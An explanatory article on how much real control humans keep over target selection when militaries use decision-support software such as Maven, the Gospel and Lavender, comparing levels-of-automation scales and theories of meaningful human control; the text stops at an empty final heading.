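# Human Control over Target Selection in Military Decision-Support Software

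## What targeting software does and what people still decide

Military targeting means choosing what or whom to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Armed forces now use decision-support systems for parts of this work. This software gathers, sorts or interprets information and may recommend a decision, but a person is supposed to make the decision. The best-known examples are American and Israeli. Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military, shows sensor data on a single map, marks possible targets and helps users assign weapons to them. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) uses pooled intelligence to recommend targets to Israeli forces. Lavender, also Israeli, searches large databases of suspected combatants and recommends whom to target.

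Armed forces that use such software usually require a person to approve an attack before it goes ahead, but it is disputed whether this requirement gives the person control. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before the US Congress in September 2026 doubted that human approval would be enough.

### How a target is chosen

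The steps leading up to an attack differ between armed forces, but the American version is public and very detailed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US targeting manual, divides them into six phases, from the commander's objectives to damage assessment. The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine and expects AI to play a bigger part, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian tabloid's account of a Bloomberg report. The 2018 text still shows how the steps fit together, though it may no longer match the rules in force.

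Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy's fuel. Analysts study the whole fuel system, its wells, pipelines, refineries and depots, and work out which parts the enemy could least do without and how long repairs would take. Detection comes next, when a satellite image shows a group of storage tanks that nobody had listed. Identification means establishing what the site is and what it does for the enemy, and the analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, coordinates and legal information about it. An analyst or software then nominates the site, which means proposing it as a target. People and objects can be nominated too. In the American process, nomination happens twice, first to start detailed research on the site and then, after that research, to put it forward for attack in a particular period.

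The checks come between the two nominations. Intelligence agencies may vet the target by giving an opinion on whether the site is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets with a high risk of error or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander may go ahead whatever the agencies conclude. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may shoot. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

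Specialists next choose the weapon and estimate how much harm the attack might do to civilians. Under the American rules, no formula or casualty figure alone decides whether a strike goes ahead, and cases above a set level of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander finally receives a ranked list of targets and approves, rejects or changes it. Forces may not attack a nominated target without this human approval. How far anyone should trust the list depends on the people who worked on it earlier. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that there may be hundreds of them, working over months. After the attack, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another strike.

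All this describes deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up or come within reach during the operation, usually within the current 24 hours, typically something like a mobile missile launcher that leaves its shelter. Its steps are find, fix (confirm the identity and exact location), track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step alone includes validating the target, choosing the weapon, estimating civilian harm and getting approval. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of care but accept that staff will know less about the target before they strike it. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the whole sequence, with far less coordination and a much shorter approval. Many offices have time to spot a mistake when the target is a refinery, but not when it is a launcher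 that may soon drive off.

### What software can do at each step

Militaries turned to software because they collect more data than their analysts can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 statement by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System, said that before such tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

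Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for objects, and the software marks each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. The software also combines feeds from different sensors. In 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources and showed on one map information that analysts once had to piece together from separate systems and even printouts.

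People are harder to identify than vehicles because a picture seldom shows that someone belongs to an armed group. Software can instead compare data on a person's habits and movements, known as the "pattern of life", with data on people already under suspicion, and flag whoever resembles them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give this as an example of how software generates target lists. Because the score measures resemblance, a doctor or a relative who visits the same houses might also score high, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough.

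Other functions rank targets and match them with weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected object, sees which forces nearby could strike it, compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack from the same screen. An algorithm can propose and rank the candidates. Targeting software can also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work with text. Maven users can run them on documents they upload, and a Palantir demonstration from 2023 showed an assistant proposing courses of action in reply to an analyst's questions. The same tools could, with little change, draft the written case for a target, which staff now prepare from the folder. Blanchard and Bruun also mention suggestions that software could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure, and they list damage assessment after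 the attack among its uses.

The software makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. By March 2026 every regional command of the US military was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The figures it cites are not evidence for this claim, because they measure people, targets and time but not mistakes, which some of the staff in the larger cell were presumably in a position to notice.

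People still set the objectives, judge whether an attack is lawful and approve it. But the software affects their decision well before they approve anything. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that ranks targets influences which of them the user looks at. A wrong label from the detection step can also carry over into the ranking, the choice of weapon and the written summary, so the approver may mistake one error for several pieces of evidence that agree.

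### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The usual American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Schraagen observes that this definition does not require AI. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against incoming missiles, meets it using methods from the 1970s. After a person switches it on, it fires at whatever matches preset limits on speed and angle of approach. There are competing definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) told the US Congress that international forums have not agreed on one. Writers also routinely conflate the categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

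According to Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle attacks the bus unless something prevents it, but when decision-support software makes the same mistake, someone still has to believe the output and act on it.

Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, gives the common military meanings of three phrases for the human's role. A person "in the loop" has a direct part in the decision, for example because the weapon will not fire until somebody presses a button. A person "on the loop" watches a system that can carry out the attack without human input, and can override it throughout. When the person is "out of the loop" (Wood writes "off the loop"), nobody can guide or override the system after its release. A person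 in the loop therefore has to approve an attack, while a person on the loop can veto one that would otherwise go ahead. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems, because a weapon that a human can override still counts as autonomous. Decision-support software, at least on paper, keeps a person in the loop. Researchers have also devised scales with many more levels.

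In practice, the line between the two technologies is less firm. The Patriot air defence system can fall on either side of it, depending on its setting. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Targeting software can cross the line without a change of setting. If recommendations come fast and the operator has got used to accepting them, approval may become a formality, and Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They see this danger in the Gospel. A person still formally authorises its strikes, but according to the accounts they cite, the workflow leaves as little friction as possible between recommendation and attack.

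Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that users can automate parts of the software behind Maven until a person only approves a target and the system links sensor to weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In one of their examples, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead stressed that a human stays in the loop, which is correct but shows little about how much the human contributes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US should treat such a chain of software as a weapon system in its own right.

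### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An approver can go wrong by trusting the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software might label a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, and an analyst nominates it as a target despite having a clear picture of the lorry. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If the software marks no civilians near the aimpoint, for example, nobody may look into the courtyard where a family is sitting.

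Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement instead.

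The Vincennes case is evidence against simply telling people to distrust the machine. Better software does not remove automation bias either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A very accurate system may still do less harm overall because it errs less often, but the person who must catch the remaining errors gets little practice at it.

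### Formal role and actual control

A person's formal role is the authority that rules or procedures give them, such as the power to approve or veto. Actual control is how much their judgement changes the outcome when the machine is wrong. Legal obligations fall on the person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told the United Nations in 2025 that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, though they may use software as an aid. Neither formal authority nor legal responsibility guarantees that a person is able to judge. Wood argues that an operator who presses the button to release a weapon may still understand too little about the situation, or about the machine and its limits, to have meaningful control over the attack.

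When a person must approve a recommendation, it matters how often that person would stop a wrong one. The share of recommendations approved does not measure this. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One officer, short of time, rejects 100 nominations more or less at random. On average, that stops 10 of the wrong attacks, lets the other 90 through and discards 90 sound targets. A second officer rejects exactly the 100 wrong ones. Both officers have the same formal role and approve 90 percent of nominations, so only somebody who knows which nominations were wrong could tell the two apart.

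## Scales that grade human control over targets

Legal writers still sort weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, as DiNapoli does in *The End of the Loop* (2026), but each label covers very different jobs. An analyst who spends a day comparing possible targets is in the loop, and so is an officer who approves one every minute. Finer scales have existed since 1978. Engineers devised them to divide work between people and computers, and critics of autonomous weapons later adapted them to argue about how much of the targeting a machine may do.

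### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Nobody at the time knew how to build a vehicle that could do this alone, so the study described intermediate arrangements in which a computer takes over part of the work. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a critique of such scales, the original table ran to three pages and set out the person's functions next to the computer's, with arrows between them. Most later writers use a condensed list that describes only the computer. The table below follows the condensed list but adds the person's part.

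| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and acts on it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
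| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects in a limited time | Can veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Can ask afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never hear of the action |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Has no part |

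Several different things change between levels 1 and 10, although the numbering can be read as a single quantity rising steadily. The list of options gets shorter between levels 2 and 4. At level 6, the software no longer needs the person's approval and acts unless they veto the action. From level 7 onwards the person can't prevent the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 may decide whether somebody under attack lives, whereas the step from 7 to 8 makes no difference to them.

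A level also describes a setting, so the same machine may operate at several levels. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army guide for people who run and design air defences, used a 1992 version of the ten levels to explain that automation is rarely all or nothing. An older American command system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should fire at which threat, but its operators could also let it issue the commands itself. Switching a Patriot to auto-fire moves it from about level 5 to about level 6.

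### A separate level for each stage

The ten levels grade how someone makes a choice and carries it out, but they don't cover the work that produced the options. Suppose two analysts each choose from a shortlist of five targets. The first analyst's colleagues drew up the list by studying photographs for a week, while software compiled the second analyst's list in a minute from images that no person has seen. The second analyst is at level 3, but that rating doesn't show that the computer also did all the work before the choice.

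*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels rather than one. In targeting, one force might collect satellite images automatically but have people interpret them, choose the target and fly the mission. Another might rely on human observers to gather information and automate the analysis.

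When each stage has its own level, designers can automate one heavily and another lightly. Researchers who applied the model to command systems for robotic vehicles advised a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a moderate one for decisions unless the machine was perfectly reliable. In targeting, this arrangement leaves the decision to a person but gives the machine most of the work on which that decision depends. A person who sees only the finished analysis may have no independent way to find a mistake in it.

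### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, adapted the engineers' scales to weapons. He set out five levels in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and returned to them in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a short paper for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. He wrote the 2018 paper as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. The third column below matches his levels to their nearest equivalents on the 1978 scale.

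| Sharkey's level | Who does what | Nearest of the ten levels | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | 2 or 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
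| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases the verdicts on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. When people think fast and automatically, they settle on an explanation at once and don't look for missing information. In one example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until someone looks around and sees a wolf going after his goats. Slow, deliberate thinking can correct such mistakes, but it needs time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it. Level 2 is acceptable only if the person has that time. Sharkey is particularly worried about ranked lists, because a hurried person will tend to take whatever is at the top.

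He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, citing an experiment in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became less accurate when the computer's advice was wrong. Level 4, which gives people a veto, adds time pressure. It also reverses the law of war's presumption that civilians are protected until somebody establishes that an attack is allowed, because it treats the attack as allowed until somebody objects.

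The argument against level 4 is strong, because the attack would still go ahead unless someone vetoed it, however good the operators were. The argument against level 3 is weaker. At level 1, Sharkey requires the person selecting the target to know the current situation in the target area, have time to think and be able to call off the attack quickly. Some of these conditions could also be met at level 3. If software nominates a refinery and a board spends three weeks checking it, the process is still at level 3 and Sharkey would reject it, but he might accept the level 2 process of an analyst picking from a list in ten seconds. He addresses this danger by approving level 2 only conditionally, but does not consider a similar conditional approval for level 3. Experimental evidence that approvers do badly in one setting does not establish that every approval procedure must fail.

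### Levels that depend on the attack

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that it is a mistake to look for one level of human control that suits every weapon. They object to proposals at both extremes. The Dutch government had suggested that commanders could exercise control when they plan an attack. This may work for a known building, but it is little help with a target that appears after launch. A strict rule for all weapons might ban guns that shoot down incoming rockets, even though few people object to those guns.

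They propose that, by default, a person must choose the target, either without software or from alternatives that software suggests. These are levels 1 and 2 on Sharkey's scale, which they adopt with small changes to levels 4 and 5. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for and what it may hit, where it operates, and how it works. The "then" part gives the minimum level of control. Even under an exception, humans must make the decisions about life and death, be answerable for the attack, and be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians.

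Under one of their rules for deliberate targeting, level 3 may be enough if people have chosen and mapped a military target in advance. At this level, software may select the target, and a person must approve it. Consider a planned missile strike on fuel tanks in a fenced desert compound. Staff have studied the tanks for weeks, there are no homes nearby, and the missile flies straight there. The approver has to check only that nothing has happened since the planning to make the attack unlawful. If families fleeing the fighting have camped beside the fence, the approver must refuse.

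A change in any of the three respects can change the answer:

- If the missile circles for hours or uses machine learning to select what it hits, its behaviour is harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat this as a compelling reason to return to levels 1 and 2.
- If the target is a mobile launcher that appears in a town, no exception applies and a person must choose it. In an empty desert or on the high seas, level 3 could be enough, because the approver can still check for people who have surrendered or are wounded.
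- If rockets are flying towards an occupied base, a defensive gun may fire under level 4, with a person who can override it.

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control, but deciding which weapons belong there takes judgement. Some missiles can coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Although each missile picks its own target, which would suggest level 5, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the attack at level 1 if a person has ordered the missiles to destroy one particular line of tanks, because they consider that person to have made the targeting decision. In one mode of the British Brimstone missile, a person marks out an area and the missile searches it for something to hit. They call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile appears to choose the target. An early Brimstone that worked only in this way didn't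 fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could guide to a target with a laser.

The rules fit autonomous weapons better than decision-support software. They make an exception for deliberate targeting because, in Amoroso and Tamburrini's words, people have "actually" taken the decision at the planning stage. That may be false if a system like the Gospel proposed the target during planning. An approver who checks only for changes since planning would then not question the original choice, and perhaps nobody else questioned it either.

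### An analyst who sees 20 of 500 detections

A hypothetical case shows how much these scales can miss. Software searches drone and satellite images for rocket launchers and marks 500 possible ones. It scores them, hides 480 and shows an analyst the other 20. The analyst picks one, a commander approves it, and a pilot attacks it. The analyst "chooses from a list", which is level 2 on Sharkey's scale. This also meets the level required by Amoroso and Tamburrini's default.

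The four-stage model gives a fuller picture when each stage gets a grade from the ten-level scale:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects the images and marks 500 detections | 10 |
| Analysing it | Software scores the detections and hides 480 | 10 |
| Choosing an action | Software shows 20, and the analyst picks one | 3 |
| Carrying it out | The pilot flies to the target and releases the weapon | 1 |

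The second grade, for analysis, depends on how the interface handles hidden detections. If the analyst can open them on request, the grade is nearer level 8. If the software shows them only when it classifies them as doubtful, level 9 fits better. Level 10 applies only if nobody can recover them.

No single grade describes the whole process. The four grades average 6, the level at which a person has limited time for a veto, but nobody in this process is in that position. Reporting only the highest grade would suggest that people have no part in the attack, and reporting only the lowest would suggest that the computer has none. Reporting only the analyst's level 3 is accurate for that stage but omits the 480 detections that the machine discarded on its own.

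The omission matters even if the analyst never makes a mistake. Suppose 30 of the 500 detections are real launchers, and the 20 on the screen include 12 of them and eight farm lorries. A perfect analyst rejects the lorries, which is real control because it stops the software's error from leading to an attack. But the other 18 launchers are among the hidden detections. If all 12 visible launchers stand in villages and one of the hidden ones is in an empty field, the analyst can't choose the attack that would endanger the fewest civilians. The hidden detections may also contain evidence about the visible ones. An analyst might recognise a supposed launcher as a lorry after seeing it deliver vegetables in six other pictures that the software hid because they scored too low.

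The profile's four entries show where the machine works alone, but they don't show that the analyst's choice depends on the filtering. Choosing one of 20 after seeing all 500 is also level 3, although an analyst who had seen them all could notice a launcher that the software had wrongly dropped.

### The case against levels

Johnson and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the levels on such a scale are not a true ranking. A computer that supplies options gets a lower number than one that selects an option, because supplying them seems a smaller role. But if the computer can filter the options, and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear whether the person or the computer has more power.

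Critics also point out that people use the scale for something it was never meant to measure. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full autonomy in one small step, but later writers graded whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The grade also depends on how one defines the task. Software that marks vehicles in a photograph is fully autonomous if its task is to mark vehicles, but it does only part of the task if the task is to find lawful targets.

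Another problem is that "autonomy" can mean either the ability to work without help or freedom from outside direction. A drone that could search a valley unaided but started only when ordered would have a great deal of the first and very little of the second, so a grade in the middle of the scale would describe neither.

Johnson and colleagues prefer to start with interdependence, meaning what the person and the computer each need from the other to do their work well. For every step, designers list what the person does, what the computer does and what each depends on the other for. In the 500-detection case, the analyst depends on the software for the list, the reasons behind the ranking and some measure of confidence. The software depends on the analyst for the limits of the search and for knowledge that isn't in the images, such as a recent harvest that has put hundreds of lorries on the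 roads. Designers making this list would quickly see that the analyst needs to know about the hidden detections and can't. They could then show the analyst the cut-off score and a random sample of what fell below it. A level number offers no comparable guidance. However, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* supports the method with reasoning and a worked example, and doesn't test whether it leads to better systems.

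A year later, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, gave the Pentagon similar advice. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought these levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also observed that a system can be at more than one level at once, since a person may control some functions while the computer handles others, as in the 500-detection case. It proposed asking instead how work is shared between the computer and people of different ranks, how this changes during a mission, and what designers give up when they favour one arrangement over another.

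Researchers had hoped that levels would predict how well people work with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human work with complex systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that the predictions often don't match what happens in real operations. They suspect that models of how one person processes information leave out too much of what affects the outcome. This is a reason not to choose a level from a chart and assume that a certain quality of human control will follow.

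### Where levels remain useful

Levels are still useful in rules, which need lines that people can recognise. One such line separates level 5, where an operator's silence prevents the attack, from level 6, where it doesn't. A treaty could require that silence prevent an attack, and an inspector could in principle check the software's settings. A list of dependencies is more helpful to a designer, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini need some kind of scale, whatever its faults, for the "then" part of their rules.

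The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires in its equipment design standard that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people can't stay aware of what a system is doing just by watching it. Applied to targeting, this requirement would rule out a job that consists only of clicking "approve", even though such a job satisfies a rule that demands level 5.

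Levels are also useful in experiments. Researchers once tended to compare a task done by hand with the same task done by a machine. The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) instead used a range of intermediate levels to test whether keeping people involved would help them understand the situation and take over when necessary. Without defined levels, it would be hard to say what differed between the groups or to repeat the test. For this purpose, each level must describe a definite arrangement, but the levels don't have to form a true ranking.

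### Recent attempts to repair the scales

Newer scales are meant to keep the convenience of levels while describing the person's work better. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade AI programs by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from what the program can do, which removes one of the ambiguities that Johnson and colleagues criticised. But a single role can mislead just as a single number can. In the 500-detection case, the analyst has a large role in choosing among the 20 remaining detections but doesn't even observe the software discarding the other 480.

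*Designing by Degree*, by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, deals with this more directly. It revises an eight-level scale from NASA, giving each level a name, such as "task delegation" or "mission delegation with veto", and stating whether it puts the person in, on or out of the loop. It also allows different levels for four steps (observe, orient, decide and act) that are similar to the four stages.

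The team tried the scale on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts first went through an increasingly urgent scenario with two screen designs. One was built on level 4, where the computer proposes tasks and a person selects one, and the other on level 6, where the person sets goals and the computer pursues them. Neither was clearly better throughout, so the team combined them and showed the result to two more experts. In the combined design, software gathers and sorts the information at level 6, but the operator can also open an unfiltered view with the important items highlighted. For the analyst with 500 detections, this would mean seeing all of them with 20 marked. The drawbacks the team lists include operators losing track of which mode they are in and relying too much on the software's early work.

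The names and loop labels don't always show how much power the person has. Level 4 is labelled "in the loop", but the computer carries out its own proposal if nobody selects a task within a preset time. The combined design's "human-approved execution" mode, meant for dangerous actions, lets the system act either after explicit approval or when the time for a veto runs out, even if no human has approved the action. A targeting rule that used this label would permit attacks by default while appearing to require approval.

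The trials also do not establish that the combined design gives people more control. Four experts judged which arrangement suited the situation. They preferred different levels at different steps, which is useful to designers, but the researchers did not measure whether operators with the unfiltered view stopped more of the computer's wrong proposals than operators without it.

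## What makes human control meaningful

A level of automation describes how people and machines divide a task, but not how well people must do their part. Since 2013, campaigners, officials and philosophers have mostly debated that question under the name "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini observed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even people who want to require such control have not agreed on what it should involve. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person must control each attack, or whether it is enough to exercise control earlier, when people design, test and set limits for the machine.

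### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British group that campaigns on weapons law. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011, however, held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors alone, provided that its control system applied the law of war properly. Article 36 wanted the government to spell out what it meant by control. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, the group pointed out, and that alone is clearly not enough. It listed three requirements:

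- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. They also need to know the reason for suggesting any particular object as a target.
- A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

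An officer who approves a target because of an unexplained score has taken a positive action and may well be accountable for it, but lacks the information needed for meaningful control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions.

The group also insisted on control over *individual attacks*. One attack may include several objects, but in the group's view control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require new consideration of the target and its surroundings. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that without this reference "meaningful human control" could refer to control over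 weapon systems or over some of their functions. A commander who authorised targeting software has some control over the system, but may know nothing about a house it nominates as a target months later.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from the weapons that armed forces already use in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They thought a definition of meaningful human control would be useless if it ruled out weapons that nobody objects to. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Sharkey's group, had demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back.

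Their example of control that isn't meaningful is a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. They contrast this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines their output with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. From such cases they draw three components of meaningful control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, somebody has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

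Horowitz and Scharre's version allows much more than Article 36's list, though the two sound similar. Article 36 wants a positive human action to start each attack. Horowitz and Scharre accept automatic defensive weapons such as Phalanx, which at least 30 countries then had. People control these weapons by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and supervising them, ready to switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre also don't list accountability as a separate component, because they expect it to follow from informed decisions. A month later, CNAS (2015) told the UN weapons talks that it was describing how control works at present and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

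Horowitz and Scharre also say that no single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on the people who chose the target, and those people are then responsible for the choice. This works well when the staff are human, but if software chose the target, somebody still has to work out who takes on the responsibility a human analyst would have had.

### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which describes when people control their everyday actions. Under this theory, whatever produces an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and recognise that they ought to help, but be unable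 to leave the house. Drugs or brainwashing can also undermine control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the two conditions from one mind to systems of people and machines, and called them tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the effect. The test is whether the system would behave differently if the facts or reasons were different. Suppose a commander relies on some method to find out whether there are children at a target. The method tracks the facts if it would report children when they are present and not when they are absent. The system's behaviour must also change with the commander's reasons, so that the presence of children stops the attack.

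A system can give good results without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

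Suppose software gives an officer a list of 40 buildings, ranked by how likely each is to be a weapons store. For each building, the screen shows a score, an aerial photograph and a button marked "approve". Nobody may attack a building without the officer's approval.

Suppose that in the software's training examples, weapons stores had lorries arriving at night. A bakery whose flour arrives by lorry at night comes third on the list. The officer would never knowingly approve an attack on a bakery, but approves this one because the photograph shows only a roof and a lorry. Tracking has failed, even though the officer was free to refuse, because the score, the photograph and the decision would have been the same for a real weapons store with the same traffic. Tracking applies to the people and the interface as well as the software, so the failure lies in the whole arrangement. If staff had telephoned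 somebody in the town about each building, the same poor ranking might have done no harm.

Suppose engineers repair the software so that it distinguishes bakeries from weapons stores. Tracing can still fail. The engineers know that accuracy drops sharply in heavy rain, but they believe the army uses the list only to decide where to send a drone for a second look, so they don't realize that anyone could blame them for a strike. The officer expects to answer for the strikes but can't get the test results and doesn't know that rain affects accuracy. The commander assumes that the engineers and the officer have talked. Together they know everything necessary, but no one person understands both the software and their own responsibility for what it does, even though every attack has an approval on file.

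The tracing condition doesn't require the informed person to be the one who approves the strike. An engineer who understood both the software and its use in strikes could satisfy it, even if the approving officer did not. Similarly, a system may satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. This may surprise people who equate control with final approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it, and they think that highly autonomous systems can be under meaningful human control.

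Operators still have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. An officer who never asked about error rates may therefore share the blame, but more of it falls on the manufacturer if it kept the rates secret.

Meaningful control in this sense doesn't make an attack right, because a system could faithfully carry out a commander's terrible aims. The conditions also set no threshold for meaningful control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies them to cars and treats tracking as a matter of degree.

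### Four properties for designers

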